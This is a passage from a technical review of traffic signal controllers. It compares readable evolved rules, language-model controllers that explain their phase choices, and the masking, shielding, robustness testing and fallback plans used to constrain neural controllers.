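It is also unclear which of the additions produced the gains. EvoSignal's developers traced the finished program to three main rounds of edits, each of which changed several things at once. The second round improved travel time and queues but made waiting time worse. The developers acknowledge that their results don't isolate each rule's contribution, and propose removing or replacing single changes while keeping the rest of the code fixed. This test would take little computation, since each version needs only one simulated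 hour per scenario, and it would show an engineer which lines deserve attention. But rules can depend on one another, so removing them one at a time wouldn't reveal all of their combined effects.

None of the five papers on these searches reports a test with traffic engineers. Gu and colleagues call their programs easy for people to understand and verify, and Lei and colleagues say that traffic engineers can directly understand and modify theirs. This claim hardly needs testing for a three-line program, but it does for EvoSignal's formulas. A useful test would have engineers predict the next phase or find a planted mistake, rather than say whether the code seems clear.

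### From one intersection to a network

Even a perfectly understood formula describes only how one intersection responds to the traffic approaching it. That traffic depends on recent signals at neighbouring intersections, which apply the same formula to their own traffic counts.

Suppose two intersections, A and B, both use 0.9·W0 + 0.1·C0. The road from A to B has room for 30 vehicles and already holds 24, all waiting at B. At A, 15 vehicles are waiting to enter the road and 10 are waiting on the cross street, so A lets the 15 go. At B, 26 vehicles are waiting on the cross street, so B keeps the 24 at a red light. Six vehicles from A fill the road. The other nine wait through their green light, or block the intersection if their drivers move forward anyway. An engineer can verify both decisions with simple arithmetic, but the formula doesn't include new arrivals or the roads beyond B, which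 determine whether the jam clears at the next decision or spreads to other streets.

Good behaviour across a network can be just as hard to see in the formula. Gu and colleagues point out that a shared program can coordinate intersections because the search rewards shorter travel times across the whole network. If a line of signals running such a program produced a run of greens, the offset between the signals wouldn't appear in the code. Engineers can set an offset directly in a fixed-time plan, but here they would have to run a simulation to find it.

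Max-pressure control has been proven to keep queues bounded across a network, under the assumptions described earlier. The proof depends on the max-pressure formula, so it doesn't carry over to a rule that ignores the exit lane until that lane holds 13 vehicles, or to a rule that leaves the exit lane out. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues offer such a proof for the rules they found, so an agency would have to rely on simulation, as it would with a neural controller.

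Readable rules that are evolved separately may not work when combined. In SignalClaw, Lei and colleagues evolved a rule for special events on its own, and the rule failed badly when they added it to the full system because it had evolved to manage all the traffic by itself. They had to evolve each rule with the others already in place.

Reading a rule helps an engineer choose what to simulate. An engineer who reads the Hangzhou program might try an exit lane with 12 and then 13 vehicles, and one who reads LI × DI² might fill the exit road. Other problems may appear only when traffic is heavy across the whole network. EvoSignal's developers ran five searches that gave most weight to travel time and queue length, two of them on Jinan traffic. When they tried the two Jinan programs on Hangzhou's roads, average waiting times differed by less than half a second in the lighter of two recorded traffic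 patterns and by about 11 seconds in the heavier one. They also simulated 24,000 vehicles an hour on the same roads, about eight times as many as in the lighter pattern. The mean and spread they report imply waiting times of about 118 seconds under one program and 508 under the other. Each program ran only once in each scenario, so chance may account for part of the difference.

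## Language models that choose the signal and give reasons

Readers need to be comfortable with formulas and decision trees to understand controllers written in those forms. A large language model can take a written description of the traffic, choose a phase, and explain its choice in words in the same reply. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLMLight* that this makes control more transparent because every decision comes with a detailed rationale. Ault and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to explain a light change in one sentence, and a language model controller can write that sentence for them. Such a controller could suit agencies with too few signal staff to study a policy.

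These controllers still choose the phase with a neural network, one far larger than earlier controllers used. The best version of LLMLight has 13 billion parameters, compared with CoLight's 19,337 at one Jinan intersection. Nobody can read LLMLight's complete decision rule, so an operator has only its written reasons, which help to diagnose a fault only if they faithfully explain the choice of phase.

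### From lane counts to a written decision

LLMLight counts vehicles on each incoming lane as queuing if they are moving below a set speed. It counts the rest as approaching, with a separate total for each of three stretches of the lane. A program inserts these counts into a standard prompt that describes the intersection and its four phases. The prompt also includes advice that long queues matter most and distant vehicles aren't urgent, and instructions to give an analysis first and then a phase, marked so that the program can find it.

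At one Hangzhou intersection, the counts were:

| Phase | Queuing | Approaching |
|---|---|---|
| East–west through | 5 | 5 |
| East–west left turn | 0 | 1 |
| North–south through | 2 | 7 |
| North–south left turn | 7 | 3 |

Lai and colleagues trained LightGPT, a language model, to control traffic signals. In one example they print, it compared the four phases, identified the north–south left-turn lanes as having the most queuing vehicles, and gave them green. A driver could follow this explanation, but a single line of code that always picks the longest queue would have made the same choice, both here and in two other printed cases. Even if an engineer infers this rule from the explanation, the text does not guarantee that LightGPT will use the same rule next time.

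Written reasons can make bad decisions easy to spot. Given the same intersection, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the phase with the fewest vehicles would help most, and chose the east–west left turn, where no vehicles were queuing. CoLight would have shown the same mistake only as a slightly higher Q-value for that phase.

### How LightGPT learns

LightGPT's training has three stages. First, GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, controls simulated signals and writes out its reasoning. Lai and colleagues keep only the replies whose chosen phase has the highest Q-value according to a separate Q-network. Second, a smaller model learns to reproduce those replies. Third, the smaller model writes four replies to each prompt, the Q-network scores the phase in each, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

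Most of the improvement comes from copying GPT-4. On one Hangzhou dataset, average travel time under the 13-billion-parameter model was 723 seconds before training, 312 after the second stage and 311 after the third, compared with 319 under GPT-4. The Q-network does not evaluate the reasoning, so a reply with a false analysis and a good phase passes the filter.

Lai and colleagues showed LightGPT's decisions in five traffic scenarios to four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists. All 15 approved of the reasoning and the decisions. In one scenario, though, LightGPT wrote that the north–south left turn had fewer queuing and approaching vehicles than the other phases. By its own count, that phase had 2 queuing and 5 approaching, while east–west through had 0 and 3. The error didn't affect LightGPT's choice, a phase with 9 queuing vehicles. The panel's approval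 is evidence that the explanations are persuasive, but not that readers check them.

### What Traffic-R1 adds

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, objected that a language model trained to imitate a reinforcement-learning controller can't do much better than its teacher, so they used people as teachers instead. A base model suggested a phase for each of 3,000 traffic situations, a simulator tested it, and two traffic experts from a group of 11 approved or corrected it. The dataset contains only the final phases because Zou and colleagues wanted the model to develop its own reasoning.

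The model has 3 billion parameters and learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one of four replies matches the experts' phase and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the matching reply is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. A reply also earns points for putting its reasoning in the right place, but not for reasoning correctly.

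In a second stage, the model controls a simulated grid of 16 intersections, and its reward depends on queues and waiting times. Zou and colleagues divide the total reward for a run equally among its decisions, so a good decision in a bad run gets the same credit as the bad decisions in that run.

Traffic-R1 can also use information that other controllers can't, such as a report that an ambulance is coming from the east. Neighbouring intersections decide in turn, so one can send the next a written message. Zou and colleagues tested the model on 200 incidents summarised from traffic authorities' records, and it matched the recorded response in 85% of them. Two much larger general-purpose models matched it in 88% and 93%. A match is weak evidence of good reasoning, because the recorded responses aren't always easy to justify. After an accident in an eastbound lane, the recorded response was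 east–west green, but after vehicles spun out in a westbound lane, it was north–south green.

### Traffic-R1 in a Chinese city

Zou and colleagues report that Traffic-R1 manages ten intersections in a large, unnamed Chinese city and serves more than 55,000 drivers a day. Unlike in simulation, it doesn't choose each phase there. They say regulations and safety requirements make fully automatic control infeasible on public roads.

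For everyday traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of data. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a signal plan, and experts at the traffic authority review and approve it before use. The model responds in real time only to incidents, under expert supervision. This arrangement is closer to a fixed-time plan written by a language model than to the controllers in the simulations, and it gives the operators time to read the model's reasons.

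The six-week field test alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by operators. Zou and colleagues measured queues on weekday evenings from 16:00 to 19:30.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | 9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | 4.4% |
| Operators' daily working hours | 2+ | 0.5+ | about 75% |

In the paper's abstract, Zou and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that average queues fell by over 5% and operators' workload by half. They tested each method on at most 15 evenings and don't report how much queues varied from one evening to another. They also didn't compare Traffic-R1 with an adaptive system such as SCOOT. The large saving in labour may come from automating the plans rather than explaining them, since they didn't test a version without reasons. They acknowledge that they couldn't collect drivers' opinions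 or analyse how often the model's errors would make control unstable on a larger scale.

### DGLight

*DGLight* (Yu, 2026) uses a trained CoLight network to score each decision separately, which avoids dividing one reward among many decisions. The language model, which starts as a version of LightGPT, writes four replies for an intersection. A program extracts the phase from each reply, CoLight's Q-value for that phase becomes the reply's reward, and GRPO then compares the four replies.

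Suppose two of four replies choose east–west, which has a Q-value of −182, and the other two choose phases with Q-values of −185 and −190. The average is −184.75, so training reinforces both east–west replies by +2.75 before rescaling, even if one correctly identifies the longest queue and the other misreads every count.

Yu's settings can also score invalid replies too highly. CoLight's reward here is minus a quarter of the queue length, so accurate Q-values can't be above zero. A reply that names no valid phase receives exactly 0, which is at least as good as the best valid choice. LightGPT had already learned the reply format, so it may seldom have given such replies.

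DGLight's average travel time differed from LightGPT's by less than 1.5 seconds on each of five datasets. It was shorter on four and slightly longer on the fifth. Yu doesn't report how much results vary between runs, so differences this small could be noise. The evidence for interpretability is one sample reply. In it, the model sensibly chooses the phase with the most approaching vehicles, but one sentence about neighbouring intersections gives identical figures for all four phases, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

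### ProcessLight

*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades the model's reasoning as well as its choice of signal phase, because a model can reason from false statements to the right phase. If training rewards the whole reply for the right phase, it also reinforces those statements.

ProcessLight divides each decision into six steps: matching phases to movements, local demand, congestion downstream, neighbouring intersections, recent trends, and fairness to those who have waited longest. In each step, the model states up to three claims in a fixed notation, such as that the east–west left turn has the longest queue. A program can check these claims against the traffic data. If any claim is false, the step scores −1. Otherwise, the step's score is the fraction of a larger model's key claims that it includes.

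Zhao and colleagues also estimate how much each step matters to the choice. They delete one step at a time and measure how far the probabilities of the four phases shift. Dividing each shift by the total for all six steps gives an importance I, and the final result then counts towards that step's training with the weight

w = (1 − η) + η·K·I

where K is the number of steps and η is 0.6. A step responsible for half of the total shift has a weight of 0.4 + 0.6 × 6 × 0.5 = 2.2, and a step that makes no difference has a weight of 0.4. Training compares steps only when the replies they belong to have made matching claims up to that point.

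Average travel time in seconds fell as the grading became more detailed:

| Training | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Copying examples only | 321 | 352 |
| Adding a reward for the final result | 306 | 334 |
| Adding a score for each step | 294 | 321 |
| Full method | 289 | 315 |

The gain from scoring the steps is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.5 seconds for the full method in Jinan. The last improvement in Jinan is about the same size as that variation. ProcessLight's results also depend on information about neighbouring intersections. Without it, average travel time in Jinan was 301 seconds, slightly worse than LLMLight's 297.

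In another test, Zhao and colleagues added errors to replies for 100 traffic situations. A reward based only on the result pushed 22% of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction, while the step scores pushed every step in the right direction. The 22% depends on how many errors the researchers added. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because they created false claims by reversing true ones, a kind of error the checking program can catch.

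### Do the written reasons determine the choice?

A language model can cite facts about traffic that are true but did not determine its decision. In ProcessLight's sample reply, the model chooses the east–west left turn and cites its pressure, its queue, and the five decisions since it last had green. The prompt had already ranked the phases by pressure, with this one at the top. The model may have weighed all three facts, or it may have copied the top phase from the ranking and added the rest because training required it.

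*EvoSignal* argues that a written rationale does not reveal the complete decision rule or show that the rationale faithfully explains the chosen phase. Zou and colleagues criticise systems in which a language model explains another controller's decisions, because the explanation can differ from the controller's real logic. They cite Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju's *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), on the unreliability of language models' explanations. This criticism also applies to Traffic-R1, even though the same network produces the reasons and the phase, because its training rewards only the phase and the format.

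How researchers prepare the training examples adds to the doubt. For ProcessLight, a simulator tests every phase to find the best one, and a large language model then writes reasoning that leads to it. The smaller model therefore starts by learning from justifications written after the answer was known.

These models write their analysis before they name a phase, so the analysis can influence the choice. Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence that it does by deleting steps from the analysis. They grouped traffic situations by the main factor that made one phase best, such as downstream congestion. Deleting the step about that factor shifted the phase probabilities more than deleting the other steps.

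However, this result shows only how much the steps matter relative to each other. The six importance scores always add up to 1, so a step could score 0.6 even if deleting it moved the probability of a phase only from 90% to 89%. Zhao and colleagues calculate the scores used in training before the main training begins, from text written by the larger model rather than by the finished controller. The traffic data also stays in the prompt when a step is deleted, so the model can still use facts that the step contained.

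A stricter test would change LightGPT's written analysis but not the traffic data. If a researcher changed "7 queuing" to "0 queuing" in the analysis and LightGPT still chose the north–south left turn, the written queue couldn't have determined the choice. The reverse test would change something the analysis never mentions, such as the order in which the prompt lists the phases. If LightGPT then chose a different phase, its explanation would have left out something that affected the choice.

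Engineers can also ignore the model's stated reasons and search for the smallest change in traffic that would alter the decision, as they could with PressLight. LLMLight's prompt contains 32 vehicle counts, so changing one or two of them by one vehicle each gives at most 2,048 variations, which the 8-billion-parameter LightGPT could test in about eight minutes.

A faithful explanation can still mislead if it describes the wrong action. In one published reply, Traffic-R1 gives a green light to north–south through traffic because students are waiting to cross, but the reply describes the phase as a pedestrian crossing. An operator who read only the text might believe that all vehicles had a red light.

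### Delay, cost and inconsistency

Writing out reasons takes time. Lai and colleagues measured how long each model took to reply and estimated what it would cost to run.

| | GPT-4 | LightGPT, 13 billion parameters | LightGPT, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intersection | 8.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 20 intersections at once | 13.0 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
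| Annual cost for 1,000 signals | $16.8 million | $449,000 | $225,000 |

Traffic-R1 takes less than two seconds on average to respond. Such delays would be a problem for a controller that decides every five seconds, as IntelliLight does, but they matter less for LLMLight, whose greens last 30 seconds. LLMLight could start its analysis before the green ends, though its vehicle counts would then be a few seconds old. CoLLMLight, a version for cooperating intersections, runs the reasoning asynchronously to keep control responsive.

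Most of the computation goes into generating the text. Traffic-R1 generates an average of 437 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. At roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 2.6 trillion operations, or about 25 million times as many as CoLight uses for a decision. Control programs like *EvoSignal*'s avoid this computation because the language model runs only before they go into service.

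Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same traffic can lead to different phases. Lai and colleagues set this randomness to zero or close to it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with five random seeds, max-pressure control gave the same travel time with every seed, while ProcessLight's varied by a few seconds. To replay a disputed decision, an agency would need to save the reply and the random seed as well as the traffic counts. According to *OracleTSC*, existing methods that use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models for signal control are also notably unstable and improve only a little on the original models.

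### Letting the language model advise

Some researchers keep the language model but don't let it control the lights. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) uses a small neural network to forecast queues, waiting times and lane occupancy. A formula adds up the forecasts for each phase, and the phase with the highest total becomes the proposal. The language model reviews the proposal, and a safety filter checks the model's recommendation before it is applied.

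In Shi's example, the north–south approaches have had a green light for 25 seconds. The forecast for the next minute is queues of 24 and 27 vehicles on those approaches and 10 and 9 on the east–west approaches. The formula proposes a longer green. The language model also recommends extending it by ten seconds and gives the much longer predicted north–south queues and waits as the reason. The filter allows the extension because the total of 35 seconds is below the 45-second limit. If the language model had recommended 30 more seconds, the filter would have cut the extension to 20.

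Shi reports that no signal timings broke the constraints after filtering, as the filter is designed to ensure. The filter doesn't check the explanation, which is post-hoc because the language model writes it after the formula has made its proposal. Shi's sample prompt leaves out lane occupancy, which the formula includes, so the explanation couldn't mention occupancy even if it had decided the proposal. An engineer could find the real reason for the proposal in the formula's totals.

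Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, use the language model only for incidents. They object to letting it control signals directly because replacing existing equipment is expensive, language models are too slow for phase changes, and a model that generates false information might give a green light to a blocked road. Instead, the model receives the time, place and type of an incident, looks up similar reports, and adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which keeps running the signal at its normal speed.

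These settings have a meaning in traffic, so an operator can check them. In the max-pressure example from the first section, east–west had a pressure of 8, with 5 from the westbound movement. If a crash blocked the westbound lane, the language model could set that lane's discharge rate to zero. East–west pressure would then fall to 3, equal to north–south. The operator could see the new rate, confirm the blockage on camera, and correct the setting if the model had picked the wrong lane, without relying on its written reasons.

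*VLMLight* describes a third arrangement, in which a language model leaves routine traffic to a fast reinforcement-learning policy and passes critical situations to a group of language models that reason about the phases and check the rules. Emergency vehicles waited up to 65% less than under reinforcement learning alone, and performance in ordinary traffic fell by less than 1%. But the routine decisions come without reasons, so an engineer investigating an ordinary complaint would still have to explain a neural controller.

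## Limiting and testing a neural controller instead of reading it

Shi's safety filter cuts an overlong green to 45 seconds, whatever reason the language model gave for it. Engineers can treat any neural controller this way, restricting what it can do and testing how it behaves instead of reading the network.

### The case for guarantees

Operators are responsible for what happens on the street, and being able to read a controller's rule only partly helps them with that. An engineer can see from the max-pressure formula that a car on a side street might wait indefinitely, but protecting the driver requires a maximum wait, and the same limit would work with CoLight. A limit applies to every decision, including those in traffic nobody examined, and it stays in force when a developer retrains the network. Limits are also short and readable, so an agency with few staff can check them once instead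 of studying a new formula after every update. SCATS operators already rely on limits in this way.

The argument's weakness is that a limit covers only the behaviour somebody thought to write down. The dispute is therefore largely about how much bad behaviour engineers can list in advance and how much of the rest they can find by testing.

### Conflict monitors and fixed timings

The last safeguard is a hardware device called the signal monitor, or conflict monitor, which checks the lit lamps against a table of movements that may have green together. If northbound and eastbound through traffic both get green, the monitor takes over and sets the signals flashing, whether the command came from a timetable, a formula or a neural network. But it acts only after a dangerous display has begun, so engineers also need to keep the controller from producing one.

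Minimum greens and clearance times help limit what a neural controller can do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, the network chooses among eight pairs of compatible movements. Ordinary code runs the yellow and all-red intervals and queries the network only when a change is possible.

### Removing forbidden actions

Action masking removes dangerous choices before the network picks one. Whether a choice is dangerous can depend on timing. For example, stopping pedestrians may be fine ten seconds after they got green, but not after five.

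Suppose a network gives three phases scores of 2, 1 and 0, which a softmax function converts into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first phase is forbidden at that moment, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number. The other two probabilities rise to 73% and 27%, and the first falls to zero, so the network can't choose the forbidden phase however high its original score was.

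Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built such a mask for an intersection in Lemgo, Germany, which they simulated with measured rush-hour traffic. They drew a graph with eight phases as points and the permitted changes as arrows. Each arrow has a safety function:

f(p→q, H, D) = 1 if the signal may go from phase p to phase q now, and 0 otherwise

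H is the sequence of phases so far and D their durations. For example, a phase in which pedestrians cross must last at least 10 seconds, and a change from east–west to north–south traffic must pass through an all-red phase. In the graph, each phase also has an arrow to itself, which lets it continue until it reaches its maximum duration. An engineer can check the whole graph without looking at the neural network.

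Müller and Sabatelli compared masking with their earlier design, in which a safety layer checked the network's choice afterwards. If it was illegal, the layer kept the current phase, or moved to the next one when time had run out. A third version added comfort rules to the mask. These rules stopped the controller from turning a road's signal red, waiting through the all-red phase, and then turning it green again because more vehicles had arrived. The researchers trained each version five times. The waits below are the longest in each lane or at each crossing, averaged over the best three networks.

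| | Safety layer | Masking | Masking with comfort rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, best three networks | −749 | −707 | −750 |
| Reward, all five networks | −963 | −721 | −757 |
| Longest vehicle wait | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Longest pedestrian wait | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

Two of the five networks with the safety layer got stuck on poor policies, so comparing only the best three overstates how well that design performs. Müller and Sabatelli think masking helps because the network has fewer choices to explore. Outside traffic control, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also found that blocking unsafe actions beforehand worked better than correcting them afterwards.

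Masking alone made pedestrians wait longer, although the controller met every safety rule. The reward counted a pedestrian's wait a quarter as much as a vehicle's, and nothing in the graph limited how the network distributed delay.

### Correcting the network's output

A legal phase can let vehicles turn left across oncoming traffic if the turning drivers give way. Engineers call this a permitted left turn, as opposed to a protected one, where drivers turn on a green while oncoming traffic must stop. *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used rules from a US signal timing manual for when a permitted turn is too dangerous. One rule forbids it if more than 15% of oncoming drivers exceed 45 miles per hour. When the network chose a phase that broke a rule, the program turned the left-turn signal red.

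Du and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the reward, so that the network would learn to avoid unsafe turns by itself. To produce enough collisions to count, they made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the intersection. Correcting the output cut collisions by 94% at an artificial intersection and by 86% at a real one in Cologne. The penalty cut them by over 99% at the artificial intersection. In a further test there, with ten runs for each controller, the results were:

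| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, no safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Neural, corrected output | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Neural, penalty in the reward | 16.6 | 0.0 |

The network without safety rules used a different learning algorithm, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a controller trained only to reduce delay caused over three times as many collisions as a timetable. The counts are useful for comparing controllers but don't predict real crashes, because they depend on how reckless the simulated drivers were.

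Du and colleagues expected the correction to prevent every collision, and watched replays to find out why it hadn't. In some cases, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming driver entered on yellow. In others, a vehicle that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection when the light turned red. The left-turn rules covered neither case. The penalty did better, with no collisions in these tests, but it doesn't guarantee safety, since a trained network can still make an unsafe choice in new traffic.

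Rules that depend on traffic also need accurate data. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a general method for blocking unsafe actions, but the method guarantees safety only in the absence of uncertainties. Müller and Sabatelli's timing rules need only a clock and a record of past phases, but a left-turn rule can fail if a detector misses an oncoming car.

### Testing with broken detectors

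An engineer can test a network without reading it by setting up difficult traffic in a simulator and measuring the result. Chen and colleagues say learned controllers need a way to cope with detector failure before they can be used on the street, so broken detectors are an obvious condition to test first.

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulated one intersection where detectors failed at random. In the first test, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing at each step and a broken one had a 5% chance of recovering, so about one in six was broken at any time. Broken detectors reported empty lanes. A controller trained without failures became very unreliable.

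Controllers trained with detector failures had average travel times of 215 to 437 seconds, depending on the type of failure and the training method, compared with 202 seconds when all detectors worked. Much of that range depended on whether training used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The worst result was 286 seconds with dropout and 437 seconds without it. For comparison, actuated control with working detectors took 300 seconds, and a fixed timetable, which needs no detectors, took 341. Networks trained with and without dropout performed about equally well when all detectors worked, so tests under normal conditions alone would not have revealed the difference.

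### Testing with different traffic

The 2026 robustness evaluation trained one network on a single demand pattern (A) and another on three (A, B and C), then compared both with actuated control at a simulated intersection. It optimised the actuated control separately for each test pattern but didn't retrain the networks, which makes the comparison demanding for them.

The 11–32% cuts in delay came from pattern A, where both networks beat actuated control on all eight movements by similar amounts. The researchers then tested patterns that neither network had seen, and measured how far each pattern differed from the training patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. Pattern E was fairly close to A, at 0.216, and both networks beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern D, which was much further away at 0.603, the first network did worse than actuated control for eastbound traffic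 going straight and turning left.

The second network still did better than actuated control on most movements in pattern D. However, D was only 0.349 away from pattern B, which the network had seen in training, so this result required less generalisation than it might seem. The network did slightly worse than actuated control on the northbound and southbound left turns, which had just 60 vehicles an hour. The researchers note that a network trained to minimise total delay may give small streams less priority. They didn't test very light traffic, traffic far above capacity or detector failures.

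In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) simulated a Kuwaiti intersection, where smaller shifts in traffic caused less trouble. With 15% more traffic than in training, average delay was 29 seconds under the network and 47 under actuated control. A network trained on weekdays still outperformed actuated control on Fridays and Saturdays, the local weekend.

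### Testing with blocked lanes

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) blocked lanes at random places and times in five simulated road networks. Drivers slowed down, changed lanes and sometimes took another route. On an artificial grid, average travel time under one neural controller rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 when incidents began.

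The results also show why an agency should include its existing controller in the test. At three intersections in Cologne, average travel time with incidents was 179 seconds under MPLight, the neural controller that HydraViper's trees copied, and 117 seconds under fixed-time control. Fixed-time control was also faster without incidents, averaging 76 seconds versus 111, so the incidents weren't the main reason MPLight was slower. At seven intersections in Ingolstadt, MPLight was faster than fixed-time control with or without incidents.

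Researchers disagree about whether training a controller on incidents helps. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that it did, but they trained and tested their controller on the same blockage at the same intersection. Nguyen and colleagues varied the blockages and found that networks trained without incidents often handled new incidents better than networks trained with them. They concluded that current methods aren't ready for reliable use on real streets.

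An agency can also disconnect a neural controller's outputs, run it beside the existing controller, and log where their choices differ. This puts no driver at risk, but it can't show how traffic would have responded to the neural controller's choices.

However the agency tests, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a controller gets through 300 independent simulated days without a serious jam, the agency can be 95% confident only that such jams would occur on fewer than about 1% of similar days. That could still mean three or four a year, and the limit does not apply to kinds of days the simulation left out.

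### Obeying every limit and still failing

Suppose a controller must give at least 10 seconds of green, then 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red. One car is waiting on a side street while 30 vehicles a minute pass on the main road. If the network keeps the main road green for 20 minutes, it breaks no rule, because the minimum green has long passed and the clearance times apply only when the light changes. The conflict monitor has nothing to detect. Average travel time hardly reveals the problem either, because one 20-minute wait averaged over 600 vehicles adds only 2 seconds.

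Alsaqabi's experiments include a broader failure, in which every green stayed within the limits but the network divided the time badly. The controller ran four phases in a fixed order, with greens of 15 to 60 seconds and 3 seconds of yellow. The fixed order prevents endless waits, because each approach gets another green within 192 seconds of losing the last one. But when Alsaqabi removed the penalties for queues and waiting from the reward, average delay rose from 28 to 77 seconds, compared with 49 under fixed-time control.

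### Maximum waits

The usual way to avoid leaving a car waiting indefinitely is to set a maximum wait, which an engineer can build into the mask. Once a phase has waited longer than the maximum, the program forbids every phase that isn't overdue and serves the longest-waiting phase first.

The program has to step in before a phase's wait reaches the limit. For example, a controller might have four phases, a minimum green of 10 seconds, 5 seconds for each change, and a promised maximum wait of 120 seconds. In the worst case, another phase has only just started and two other overdue phases come first. These three phases take 15 seconds each, or 45 seconds in total, so the program must step in once the waiting phase has waited 75 seconds.

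If the program relies on a detector to register waiting cars, the guarantee can fail when the detector breaks. Measuring the time since the last green avoids this problem but sometimes stops traffic on the main road for an empty side street. Rodrigues and Azevedo gave their network this time as an input to help it avoid neglecting a phase. The input can influence the network's choice but, unlike a mask, can't force it.

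A maximum wait ensures that the light turns green within a set time, but some queued vehicles may not get through on that green. At one vehicle every two seconds, a 10-second green releases about five vehicles, so the twelfth in the queue has to wait for the third green.

### Monitoring and fallback plans

A maximum wait doesn't help when the network handles a traffic pattern badly. The agency then needs to notice the problem and have another way to run the signals. It could compare each hour's traffic with the training patterns, using a measure like the one in the 2026 evaluation, and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than any it has tested. Alarms for long queues, long waits and detectors that stay at zero would catch some of the problems this comparison misses.

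The simplest fallback is a fixed-time plan, since it needs no detectors. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that switches from a neural controller to a fixed cycle of phases when its data become poor. *RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second neural network to fill in missing or falsified data. This keeps the neural controller running, but its decisions depend on another network that nobody can read.

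Agencies have to test the fallback too. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that switching from MPLight to the fixed plan during incidents would have helped in Cologne but would probably have made things worse in Ingolstadt, where average travel time with incidents was 126 seconds under MPLight and 176 under the fixed plan.

A shield can intervene less drastically by overriding single decisions. In a case study in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), a highway accident sent traffic onto smaller roads. These roads jammed under the original controller but kept moving with a shield. The shield updates its model of the traffic as it runs, so an engineer can't check it just once, as they could a fixed list of forbidden changes.

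### What operators can do without an explanation

Limits on a neural controller are enough to show that it meets formal timing standards, and they are stronger evidence of this than a readable formula would be. Tests can show whether the controller behaves reasonably, but only in the kinds of traffic the testers simulate.

This approach also suits overrides, because an operator does not need to know why the network chose a phase to act on an alarm or a list of conditions in which the controller did badly.

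Local policy is harder to apply through limits. An agency can set a maximum pedestrian wait of 60 seconds and predict the effect. If it wants buses to count for more whenever traffic allows, a limit is too blunt, and the developer would have to retrain the network and repeat the tests.

Even when the controller stays within its limits, the agency needs explanations to find faults and answer complaints. If a resident complains about a 110-second red light, the agency can prove that the wait was below the promised maximum of 120 seconds, but it cannot say why the wait was so long when the main road looked empty. Limits alone also would not let operators interpret the controller's output, as the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Without a post-hoc explanation, such as the smallest change in traffic that would have ended the wait sooner, the agency can only add another rule, and extra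 rules can reduce performance, as the comfort rules did in Lemgo.

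## Whether readable controllers perform as well as neural ones

If a readable rule moved traffic as well as a neural network, an agency would have little reason to accept a network it can't read, even if it limited and tested that network well.

One view is that a readable rule must perform somewhat worse than a neural network. A large enough network can closely imitate any formula, so the best possible network is at least as good as the best possible formula. Gu and colleagues partly accept this view. They say that Ault and colleagues' formula does worse than an ordinary network because its structure is fixed.

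Others counter that training seldom finds the best possible network. Liao and colleagues argue that a network could in theory represent a rule as simple as LI × DI² but may not reliably learn it. Gu and colleagues call neural controllers over-parameterised. With thousands of adjustable numbers, a network can fit quirks in its training traffic and then do badly elsewhere, while a three-line program is too simple to overfit much.

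### The neural rivals

Most of the comparisons use the same few neural controllers. MPLight combines FRAP's pairwise comparison of phases with a pressure reward and uses the same parameters at every intersection. Advanced-CoLight adds better inputs to CoLight, including a measure of queue pressure and the number of vehicles about to arrive.

Xing and colleagues designed TinyLight for a microcontroller that costs less than $5 and has 2 kilobytes of working memory. Training starts with a large network that receives nearly 40 kinds of traffic measurement. Each block of the network has a weight α, and the weights in a layer add up to 1. Training minimises

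L = L_Q + β · Σ (−α·log α)

where L_Q is the error in the Q-values and β sets the importance of the second term. With two blocks in a layer, the second term is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 1 and 0, so training pushes most weights towards zero. The finished network keeps only two kinds of measurement and takes up 4 kilobytes. Its inputs have names, but the numbers it computes from them do not.

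### Travel times on six road networks

Gu and colleagues tested π-Light in CityFlow on six road networks, with ten runs on each. One run used the recorded traffic, and the other nine shifted each vehicle's departure by up to a minute. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

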